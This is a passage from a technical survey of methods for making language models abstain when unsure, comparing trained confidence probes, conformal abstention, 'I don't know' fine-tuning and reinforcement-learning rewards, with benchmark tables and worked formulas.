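A probe takes so little compute that a system can run it at every token and abstain before the answer is finished. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to estimate, at each point in a model's reasoning, the chance that the final answer would be correct. Generation stops when the estimate falls below a set value. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard maths problems, the open model Phi-3 got 16% right with no filter. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, against 34% for the other methods they tried. It also saved most of the compute that a filter acting before the first token would have saved. Some of the advantage may arise because a problem is hard to judge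 before the model has started on it.

### Training the score

Probes and fine-tuned estimators learn from graded answers, as trained abstention does. Like prompted abstention, they leave the answering model's weights unchanged. The model gives the same answers as before, so a filter can hide a wrong answer but cannot replace it with a right one.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that prompting alone does not give good confidence estimates and that training on about a thousand graded answers is enough to improve them. Their main test was MMLU, a set of exam questions, with the answer choices removed so that the model had to write its own answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo then graded. They measured AUROC and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

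P(True) and verbal confidence performed poorly. Their calibration did not improve as the models became more accurate, and their AUROC rose only slightly. Even the best model with a prompted score ranked its answers less well than the weakest model, LLaMA-2 7B, did with a trained score. Agreement among ten samples was well calibrated but ranked answers poorly, the opposite weakness to verbal confidence.

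Because rescaling can often repair poor calibration but not poor ranking, the case for training rests mainly on AUROC.

Kapoor and colleagues trained three kinds of estimator on up to 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets, none of which was MMLU. One was a probe, a small network on top of the model's frozen last layer. The other two used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small set of new weights, so training could also change the features that the estimator reads. One LoRA version used no prompt, and the other asked the model whether the proposed answer was correct. The probe beat the baselines on multiple-choice questions, but only LoRA with a prompt did well on open-ended ones.

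Training on a thousand graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and the gains shrank after about 5,000. The training also needed a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's predictions. Adding the penalty cut calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. The method beat the alternatives, but at that AUROC a wrong answer still gets a higher confidence score than a right one more than a quarter of the time.

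To find out why the frozen features fell short, Kapoor and colleagues replaced every answer in the training data with an incorrect option but kept the original grades. An estimator trained on this data could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. It did about as well as the probe, as did classifiers that used general-purpose sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) instead of the model's own features. The probe's performance could therefore come largely from recognising hard questions. LoRA with a prompt did much better on the original data, so it must also have learned something about whether an answer fits its question.

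The trained estimates transferred quite well. The training data contained almost no social science, yet the estimates were about as good on those subjects as on others. LoRA with a prompt, trained only on multiple-choice questions, beat a probe on open-ended questions even though the probe had been trained on them. LoRA with a prompt also gave lower confidence to questions with no known answer.

The hardest test used 62 easy programming problems, a kind of task absent from the training data. Compared with the prompted score, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B, from 0.47 to 0.70 for its instruction-tuned version, and from 0.57 to 0.80 for LLaMA-2 7B. But LLaMA-2 7B solved only two of the problems (3.2%), so its AUROC means very little. Calibration improved greatly for Mistral 7B and got slightly worse for the other two. A developer could still use the estimates to rank programs, but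 couldn't assume that programs given 80% confidence would be correct 80% of the time.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that one model can learn to score another's answers, so a company could train an estimator on an open model and use it to filter a closed model's answers.

Terven and colleagues' results with a newer model support the case for training. They collected 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 questions and trained a LoRA estimator on them, leaving the answering model unchanged. AUROC on new trivia questions rose from 0.779 to 0.852. When they used the same grades only to refit the rescaling formula, AUROC stayed at 0.779. The grades helped because the estimator could learn new features from them. At the same two thresholds as before, the trained filter answered 31% of the questions instead of 20%, and its selective risk fell from 23% to 14.5%.

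The verdict on frozen features now looks too harsh. Zhang and colleagues' probe used only frozen features and was the most consistently strong of the four scores they tried. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which concerns models that grade other models' work, found that simple probes were better calibrated than verbal confidence and used about a tenth of the computation that repeated sampling needs. The results probably differ because of the choice of test questions. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each dataset and tested it on more questions from the same dataset, while Kapoor and colleagues trained on a mixture and tested on a different benchmark. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a classifier on hidden states did worse when its training questions came from other datasets. A frozen probe seems sufficient if the graded questions used to train it resemble the ones users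 will ask.

A filter may also need refitting when the developer updates the model. Zhang and colleagues trained their models to answer more accurately and then tested the confidence scores again. On Llama 3.1 8B, mean log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often ranked answers much worse than before. The probe, which they refitted on the updated model, did not show this decline.

### Errors that the model repeats

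Agreement between samples is stronger evidence that the model is not guessing than that its answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data can give the same wrong answer in every sample. The entropy is then zero, and the filter accepts the answer with full confidence.

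Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors where all fifteen samples gave the same wrong answer. Althoubi reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on errors that varied. The first figure is not very surprising, because these errors were selected for agreement among the samples, and a score based on agreement can hardly flag them. More importantly, such errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew. The other methods that Tan and colleagues tested also performed poorly, but a probe that used a second model helped.

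The same pattern appears with other ways of choosing confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. For these answers, agreement had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is close to chance. The spread of probabilities at the model's final layer did better, at 0.69 and 0.73. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.58 for semantic entropy and between 0.77 and 0.92 for probes. Probes are trained on graded answers, including confident mistakes, so they can detect signs of error that never appear as disagreement.

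Reasoning may reduce a model's mistakes but let a larger share of them past a filter that looks for disagreement between answers. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would be identical. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of maths problems. It also reduced the share of problems on which the model was wrong more often than right, from 37% to 14% on average.

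### What a conformal guarantee promises

A threshold's performance on graded questions is only an estimate of its performance on new ones. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach a guarantee to the threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a score that counts how many of ten extra samples match the model's main answer.

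The developer chooses a tolerable error rate *α* and collects *n* graded questions. The rule then picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers released + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With 199 graded questions and *α* = 5%, the filter may release wrong answers to at most 9 of them. The calculation adds 1 to the error count in case the next answer is wrong. With fewer than 19 graded questions, even zero errors is too many, and the system has to withhold every answer.

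The guarantee is that the chance of giving a wrong answer to a new question is at most *α*, for any model and any score, even a useless one. This chance is averaged over the random choice of both the graded questions and the new question, so it may exceed *α* for a developer with an unlucky graded set. Stricter versions hold with high probability for the developer's actual set, but they need a larger safety margin.

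The guarantee assumes that the graded questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption holds if they are all drawn at random from the same source. It fails if users start asking about a different subject, or if the developer calibrates the filter on trivia and deploys it in a clinic. For this reason, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), which also tunes its thresholds on held-out data, claims no conformal guarantee.

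The guarantee also limits wrong answers only as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. A system that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 5 of them wrong meets a 5% target, although half its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) aims instead to limit selective risk, the share of wrong answers among the questions answered.

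If a model is wrong on a share *μ* of questions and the target selective risk is *α*, the system must abstain on at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of all questions, whatever confidence score it uses. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits this bound to Kotte. For example, a model that gets 40% of questions wrong must abstain on at least a third of all questions to meet a 10% target. The system would reach this minimum only if every answer it withheld was wrong, so a real filter has to withhold more.

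Any such guarantee covers errors as the grader counts them. On Temporal Sequences, a dataset with many long answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 grades by hand. A common word-overlap measure had misjudged 45, while a grader that used a language model misjudged 4. With the better grader, their filter kept errors within the target and abstained much less on this dataset than a filter based on log-probability. On the short answers of TriviaQA, the two filters were about equal.

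Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement cannot detect mistakes the model makes with complete certainty. Such errors don't break the guarantee, but if too many wrong answers match all ten extra samples, even the highest threshold short of total abstention releases more errors than *α* allows, so the rule withholds every answer.

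## Supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of graded answers as a trained confidence filter, but to change the answering model itself. A developer pairs the questions the model can answer with answers and the rest with a reply such as "I don't know", then trains the model on these pairs. The tuned model then declines without a special instruction or a separate scoring step.

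### Building the training set

The developer first has to find out which questions this particular model can answer. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open chat model, in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They had the model answer 87,622 trivia questions from TriviaQA ten times each, with some randomness in its choice of words. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, a check that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time.

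The next step is to choose a cut-off, the minimum share of correct answers for a question to count as known. Cheng and colleagues set it at 1.0, so the model had to be right ten times out of ten. The training target for a known question is one of the model's own correct responses, and for any other question it is a fixed reply that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".

Fine-tuning then minimises the usual loss,

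*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the target reply and *N* is the number of tokens in it. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the target. Nothing in the formula refers to knowledge. To abstain correctly on new questions, the model has to pick up something that the "unknown" training questions have in common. That could be an internal sign of weak recall, or it could be the topic or wording of the questions.

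The cut-off strongly affects which questions get the "I don't know" label. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting it right ten times in a row, so a cut-off of 1.0 labels about 40% of such questions "I don't know". Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) used a much lower cut-off in *Alignment for Honesty*, counting a question as known if at least one answer in ten was right. A question with three right answers out of ten would train a model to answer under their rule and to decline under a cut-off of 1.0. The cut-off works like the threshold *t* in the earlier penalty arithmetic, except that training builds it into the weights.

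### Answers marked "sure" or "unsure"

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) sorts training questions by whether the model answers them correctly on a single try. It then adds the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" after each answer in the training data, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The tuned model answers first and then says whether it is sure, so a developer can treat "unsure" as an abstention or use the probability of "sure" as a confidence score.

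For questions that the model got wrong, the training example contains the correct answer followed by "I am unsure", so it teaches the model a fact and doubt about that fact at the same time. A second variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, which is closer to Cheng and colleagues' method. A third variant sorts the questions without checking the answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions whose answers have the highest entropy get "I am unsure".

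Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. On average precision, which rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. In all 12 comparisons, the entropy variant also beat an ordinary fine-tuned model filtered by agreement among ten answers. This is useful because the tuned model doesn't need to generate ten answers to each new question.

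They also tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. On questions with false premises, the tuned LLaMA-7B declined 97% of the time. An ordinary fine-tuned version declined 18% of the time, even though its prompt allowed it to decline. Because none of the questions are answerable, a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

### Putting the confidence into the reply

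Yang and colleagues compared four ways of writing the target replies, using 8,000 TriviaQA questions and ten sampled answers to each. "Absolute" uses plain correct answers for known questions and a fixed apology for unknown ones. "Confidence-Num" adds a number to the known answers, such as "I'm about 90% confident". "Confidence-Verb" uses words instead, such as "I'm absolutely certain". "Multisample" trains on all ten samples, with each wrong one replaced by the apology. If the model was right three times out of ten, the training set contains the question three times with an answer and seven times with an apology, so the proportion of apologies reflects the model's uncertainty without any reply stating it.

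"Alignment for Honesty" uses three measures to compare a model before and after a change. Prudence is the share of abstentions among questions that the original model failed and the new one still doesn't answer correctly. Over-conservativeness is the share of abstentions among questions that the original model answered correctly. The honesty score is the average of prudence and 100% minus over-conservativeness. A model that never abstains scores 50, and a model that abstains at random also scores 50 on average, however often it abstains. The score therefore rises above 50 only if the model abstains at a higher rate on the failed questions than on the others.

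The table gives their TriviaQA results for Llama-2-13b-chat.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0% | 50.0 | 73.7% |
| Prompt allowing abstention | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6 | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9 | 71.3% |
| Confidence-Num | 61.1% | 12.4% | 74.4 | 69.8% |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1 | 73.3% |
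| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9 | 68.9% |

Compared with the prompted model, three of the four trained versions abstained on more of the questions the model failed and on fewer of those the model could answer. The fourth, Multisample, abstained more on both. Accuracy here counts as correct any reply that expresses doubt but still contains the right answer, which probably inflates the accuracy of the two confidence versions.

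The training also carried over to other questions. On 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have known, the prompted model abstained on 29%, Absolute on 34% and Confidence-Num on 87%. On 1,000 questions the model had shown it could answer, over-conservativeness was 1.5% for the prompt, 8.0% for Absolute and 5.1% for Confidence-Num. A control model trained to give the correct answers to unknown questions, instead of apologies, lost 12 points of accuracy on these familiar questions. Yang and colleagues take this to suggest that training a model to answer beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up.

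### A prompt and training on the same model

Cheng and colleagues ran the most complete early comparison of prompted and trained abstention. For the prompted version, they instructed Llama-2-7b-chat to "only reply with 'I don't know'" if it didn't know the answer. They trained the supervised version on the dataset described above.

The supervised data never show the model that declining a known question is a mistake. Preference training does, because it uses pairs of replies, one better than the other. Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on half the data and then sampled its answers to the other half. For a known question, the better reply was a correct answer and the worse one was "I don't know". For an unknown question, "I don't know" was better than the model's wrong answer. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

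−log σ(*β* log[π(*w*|*x*)/π₀(*w*|*x*)] − *β* log[π(*l*|*x*)/π₀(*l*|*x*)]).

*w* is the better reply, *l* is the worse one, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start, σ is the function from the earlier calibration formula and *β* is a constant. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely, and the worse one less likely, than under π₀. Cheng and colleagues had to add a little of the ordinary supervised loss because the model sometimes garbled its fixed refusal. Without this addition, DPO scored no better than the prompt.

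A reward model trained on the pairs was used to choose the best of ten sampled answers and for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The last version, instruction relabeling, trains on datasets with different cut-offs.

The main measure, the truthful rate, is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or declines when they are labeled "unknown". The test sets were TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and ALCUNA, which asks about invented entities. The last row of the table is a model that declines every question, so its score is the share of questions labeled "unknown".

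| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: justified abstention | TriviaQA: truthful | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: justified abstention | Natural Questions: truthful | ALCUNA: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% | 19.75% | 41.72% | 61.47% | 91.67% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% | 15.93% | 53.99% | 69.92% | 98.01% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% | 20.91% | 45.60% | 66.51% | 98.08% |
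| Best of ten | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% | 20.55% | 47.40% | 67.95% | 98.32% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 35.90% | 40.57% | 76.47% | 23.13% | 42.08% | 65.21% | 92.66% |
| Instruction relabeling | 27.36% | 48.55% | 75.91% | 15.40% | 56.90% | 72.30% | 98.96% |
| Decline everything | 0% | 54.95% | 54.95% | 0% | 75.35% | 75.35% | 100% |

On TriviaQA, supervised fine-tuning raised the truthful rate by about 8 points but reduced correct answers by about 9 points. The tuned model declined 65% of the questions, including 43% of those that the original model had answered correctly ten times out of ten. DPO avoided this loss, giving slightly more correct answers than the prompt and 9 points more justified abstentions.

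### What the truthful rate rewards

Natural Questions is harder for this model, and 75.35% of its items carry the "unknown" label. A model that declined every question would have a truthful rate of 75.35%, higher than the best trained model's 72.30%. Any model scoring below 75.35% could raise its expected score by randomly replacing answers with "I don't know." The six methods also rank in the same order by truthful rate as by justified abstentions. The gains on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that training taught the model to tell known questions from unknown ones. The ALCUNA results are even weaker evidence, because every question there deserves an abstention.

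TriviaQA is a fairer test, since a model that declined every question would score only 54.95%. But the measure still gives full credit for declining a question that the model answers correctly nine times out of ten.

In the comparison, DPO and best-of-ten beat this prompt on both datasets, with more correct answers and more justified abstentions. A model can't increase both just by declining more often. On Natural Questions the margins are small, about 1 point for correct answers and 4 to 6 points for justified abstentions.

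Cheng and colleagues tried only one wording of the prompt, so their comparison can't show how much better training is than prompting in general. The test also favored the trained models, because they had learned from labels based on the same ten-out-of-ten standard that the test used, while the prompt didn't define "know". The main results also leave out the share of wrong answers, so they don't give selective risk for the prompt or for DPO.

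### Cut-offs and an instruction for caution

Cheng and colleagues repeated the supervised training with cut-offs from 0.1 upwards. A higher cut-off led to fewer correct answers, more justified abstentions and a higher truthful rate. They conclude that raising the cut-off helps the model separate what it knows from what it doesn't. Some of the rise in the truthful rate probably comes from how it is measured, because a higher cut-off labels more questions "unknown" and the model then gets credit for abstaining more often.

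The instruction-relabeling version puts the cut-off in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues combined ten datasets, with cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0, and added a line to each question giving the model's "current knowledge expression confidence level". The level is 1.1 minus the cut-off, so the strictest dataset has a level of 0.1 and the most lenient has 1.0. They also added a dataset of only refusals, with a level of 0. Without retraining, a user can set the level to 0.1 for fewer mistakes or 1.0 for more answers. At each cut-off, the model's truthful rate was higher than that of a separate model trained for that cut-off.

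Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, set two cut-offs for how often the model gets a question right. Above the upper one it should answer, and below the lower one it should decline. In between, training pushes it towards its correct answers and away from its wrong ones. With the lower cut-off at 0.7, Llama-2-7b-chat had a truthful rate of 78.2% on TriviaQA and answered 37.3% of questions correctly, compared with 73.2% and 28.0% for plain supervised fine-tuning. With the lower cut-off at 0.9, correct answers fell to 15.7%.

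Their other results show that the truthful rate can be misleading. On Natural Questions, a prompted Mistral-7B model had a truthful rate of 44.4% and answered 23.6% of questions correctly. Supervised fine-tuning raised the truthful rate to 70.2% but cut correct answers to 4.8%. For Llama-2-7b-chat, their supervised fine-tuning scored slightly below the prompt on this dataset (60.3% against 61.1%), whereas Cheng and colleagues had found a gain of 8 points. The two groups used different training lengths and learning rates, which may explain the difference.

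### Labels from another model

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the labels have to come from the model being trained. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on "I don't know" datasets made from the answers of two other models of about the same size, Mistral-7B and Baichuan2-7B. They report all four outcomes for this experiment, so readers can calculate selective risk.

| Source of labels | Right | Wrong | Declined, unknown | Declined, known | Truthful rate | Selective risk |
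|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.57% | 6.00% | 46.19% | 19.24% | 74.75% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.35% | 3.31% | 50.65% | 27.68% | 69.00% | 15% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 8.85% | 1.71% | 53.07% | 36.37% | 61.92% | 16% |

When trained on labels made for other models, the model declined far more of the questions it could answer. Its answers were hardly more reliable, even though it gave only a third as many with Baichuan2's labels. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the labels must be specific to the model. But they note that the borrowed datasets contained more "I don't know" replies, which by itself makes a model decline more often. They didn't run an experiment that kept the share of these replies the same, which would have separated the two effects. Whether the result is evidence about self-knowledge depends partly on how much each effect contributed.

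Supervised fine-tuning worked better on larger models, with a truthful rate of 75.35% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 80.55% for the 70-billion one. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are better at recognizing what they know. But the 70-billion model also answered 58% of the questions correctly, twice the smallest model's share, so much of its advantage could come from knowing more.

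### Why tuned models decline too much

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trace over-abstention to two kinds of conflict in the training data. First, two questions with almost identical representations inside the model can get opposite labels because the model happened to answer one correctly and miss the other. Second, fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, so a label assigned before training may be out of date by the end. After a short round of training on material that Llama 3 8B already handled well, its scores improved on 69% of the exam questions it had tended to miss.

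To fix this, they discard "unknown" questions on which the model was improving. From the rest, they keep the known questions the model is most certain about and the unknown ones it is least certain about. They compared this method with a prompt and with plain label training. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, with selective risk calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers. The models were trained only on TriviaQA.

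| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: selective risk | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: wrong | Natural Questions: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66.8% | 33.2% | 33% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 60% |
| Prompt allowing abstention | 53.9% | 20.8% | 28% | 31.1% | 38.6% | 55% |
| Plain label training | 45.4% | 13.2% | 23% | 17.2% | 25.6% | 60% |
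| Training on filtered labels | 43.5% | 10.9% | 20% | 19.0% | 27.5% | 59% |

Training made answers more reliable on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, the model trained on plain labels declined 57% of the questions and was wrong just as often on the rest as the original model, so it did no better than withholding answers at random. The prompt did slightly better. On the same questions, training helped Llama-2-7b-chat somewhat more. Its selective risk, the error rate on the questions it answered, was 71% originally, 65% with the prompt and 63% after plain label training.

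Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure that avoids the weakness of the truthful rate. It works out as

score = *R* − *W* × (*R*₀/*W*₀),

where *R* and *W* are the shares of right and wrong answers after the change, and *R*₀ and *W*₀ are the shares before it. Random withholding shrinks *R* and *W* in proportion and so scores zero. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B scored 5.0 with the prompt, −0.1 with plain label training and 0.4 with filtered labels.

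### Cleaning out the ambiguous cases

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, remove ambiguous questions with a probe. They train it on the model's graded answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the hidden state at the end of the question. For each remaining question they calculate

*d* = (*w*·*x* + *b*)/‖*w*‖,

where *x* is the hidden state and *w* and *b* are the fitted weights. The sign of *d* gives the probe's verdict, and its size is the distance from the boundary between "known" and "unknown". Near the boundary the probe is close to guessing, with an AUROC below 0.6. An and colleagues keep only the 25% of questions farthest from it, label them by the probe's verdict and fine-tune the model on them.

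Each method's score is the harmonic mean of how well it answers known questions and how well it declines unknown ones, so a model that declines everything scores zero. The "plain labels" row reports a version of R-Tuning that replaces the answer with "I don't know".

| Method | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
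| Prompt | 48.8 | 58.7 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| Plain labels | 74.4 | 58.7 | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Cleaned labels | 77.1 | 64.0 | 77.6 | 61.6 |

Plain label training far outperformed the prompt on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, but had no advantage on Natural Questions. Cleaning the labels helped somewhat on both datasets. Even training on the 25% of questions nearest the boundary, which should be the worst choice, gave Qwen3-8B a score of 73.2 on TriviaQA. A simpler filter, which keeps only questions the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, reached 76.2. The probe's advantage over that filter is modest, but the probe needs only one graded answer per question instead of ten.

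Training can also do worse than a prompt on ALCUNA's questions about invented entities. The prompted Qwen3-8B declined 86% of these questions, the version trained on plain labels declined 78%, and the version trained on cleaned labels declined 95%.

An and colleagues also varied the share of "known" questions while keeping the training set at 20,000 examples. A larger share increased both correct and wrong answers, and they conclude that this kind of training can't eliminate over-abstention and hallucination together. *GRAIT* (2025) instead chooses the "I don't know" examples that should most influence the model's ability to decline unknown questions.

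Better selection of training examples may not be enough if wrong answers have little in common. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separately trained models to decline two kinds of false answer. After training on 1,000 examples of the first kind, a LLaMA model declined 82% of new cases of that kind. The figure was only 33% for the second kind, whose hidden states vary with the subject of the question.

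### Labels for single claims

All these methods label a whole question, which suits trivia but not a biography with thirty facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each claim in a training response. Another model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the model in training answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get one that contradicts it. A rewriting model then removes the unknown claims, and it may replace the whole response with a refusal if too little remains.

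Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on 3,468 such rewritten responses and asked it for biographies of 500 people. It declined 252 of the requests, while a model trained on the original responses declined 4. The share of claims supported by the evidence rose from 36% to 56%, while the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Their headline score rose much more, from 34 to 76, because it counts every refusal as fully supported. They describe the gain as a more conservative policy, not better factual writing at the same coverage. They found that almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model had made things up.

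## Rewarding abstention with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning requires only a score for each reply the model writes, whereas supervised fine-tuning requires a target reply for every training question. The developer sets the score for "I don't know" relative to the scores for right and wrong answers, and the model learns by trial and error which questions to decline. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

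They train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets an advantage,

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where *r* is its own reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If the reward were +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, both advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing. With the three-way reward, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the error −1. In a larger group, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, and a negative one whenever right answers outnumber wrong ones.

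### The break-even point

Suppose an abstention earns *r* instead of 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1,

so answering pays when 2*p* − 1 > *r*, or

*p* > (1 + *r*)/2.

Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 imply confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. An abstention reward of *r* gives the same threshold as a reward of 0 with an error penalty of (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*), so a reward of 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 3.

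The derivation describes an agent that knows *p* and acts on it. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a model will do either, because it only adjusts the probabilities of responses the model produces during training.

### TruthRL against a prompt and fixed labels

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Another language model graded the answers.

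For the prompted baseline, they told the unchanged model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain or didn't know. The original R-Tuning added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to each answer. In their version, they instead sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the target only if all of them were wrong.

The table shows averages over the four test sets. The abstention rates and selective risks are calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers.

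| Model and setting | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | Prompt | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Llama, documents | Prompt | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| | R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 55% |
| | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |
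| Qwen, no documents | Prompt | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
| | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |
| Qwen, documents | Prompt | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% | 55% |
| | R-Tuning | 37.7% | 35.6% | 26.7% | 49% |
| | TruthRL | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 28% |

On Llama without documents, R-Tuning tripled the abstention rate but did not change selective risk, so it did no better than withholding answers at random. TruthRL abstained about as often as R-Tuning, but it removed more than half of the wrong answers and reduced correct answers by only about one percentage point.

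Some of the gain with documents comes from Llama getting better at finding the answer, not from abstention. Wei and colleagues also trained it with the right-or-wrong reward. Although it then almost never abstained, its selective risk was 48%, compared with 59% with the prompt. The three-way reward lowered selective risk to 30%.

TruthRL did badly on the hardest set. On MuSiQue without documents, the trained Llama got 8% right and 16% wrong, so it was right on only a third of the questions it answered. A model that followed the 50% threshold would be right on at least half. The trained Llama would have earned a higher score by declining every question.

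### Rewards that follow the model as it learns

Zhu and colleagues showed that fixed "I don't know" labels can go out of date during training. GRPO avoids this problem because it is on-policy, meaning it samples each group from the current model. If the model learns an answer partway through training, correct answers start to appear in the group and abstention loses its advantage, without anyone having to relabel the question.

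Wei and colleagues tested this by adding fixed labels to their reward, so that abstaining earned +1 on any question labeled unknown before training. For Llama with documents, the average score (right answers minus wrong ones, in percentage points) fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the fixed labels, though the difference is small.

Preference training with DPO on fixed pairs did much worse, scoring −10.1, though the prompt scored lower still at −16.4. Refreshing the pairs after each round raised the score to 12.6 after three rounds, but it fell to −2.0 after the fourth. Cheng and colleagues got far better results from DPO, and the labels may explain part of the difference. They counted a question as unknown after a single miss in ten attempts, while Wei and colleagues required 256 misses out of 256 and so trained the model to abstain on far fewer questions.

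On-policy training also depends heavily on the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model got 3.6% of the CRAG questions wrong and essentially none right, and declined the rest. A grader that rejects correct answers makes answering seem riskier than it is, so the model learns to abstain more often.

### Where practice departs from the formula

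Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three abstention rewards and tested it on CRAG with documents.

| Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 24% |

The order is as predicted, but the effect is weak. A model that answered only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right should be right well over 75% of the time, since some of its answers would be near certain. The model with a reward of 0.5 was right on 76% of its answers, so it must have given many answers that were below the threshold.

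Wei and colleagues conclude that an abstention reward of 0 is best. They score models by right answers minus wrong ones, which equals the reward with *r* = 0. Their result is therefore close to what the formula predicts for that score. If the test gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with *r* = 0.5 would have the best score, about 52 to 49.

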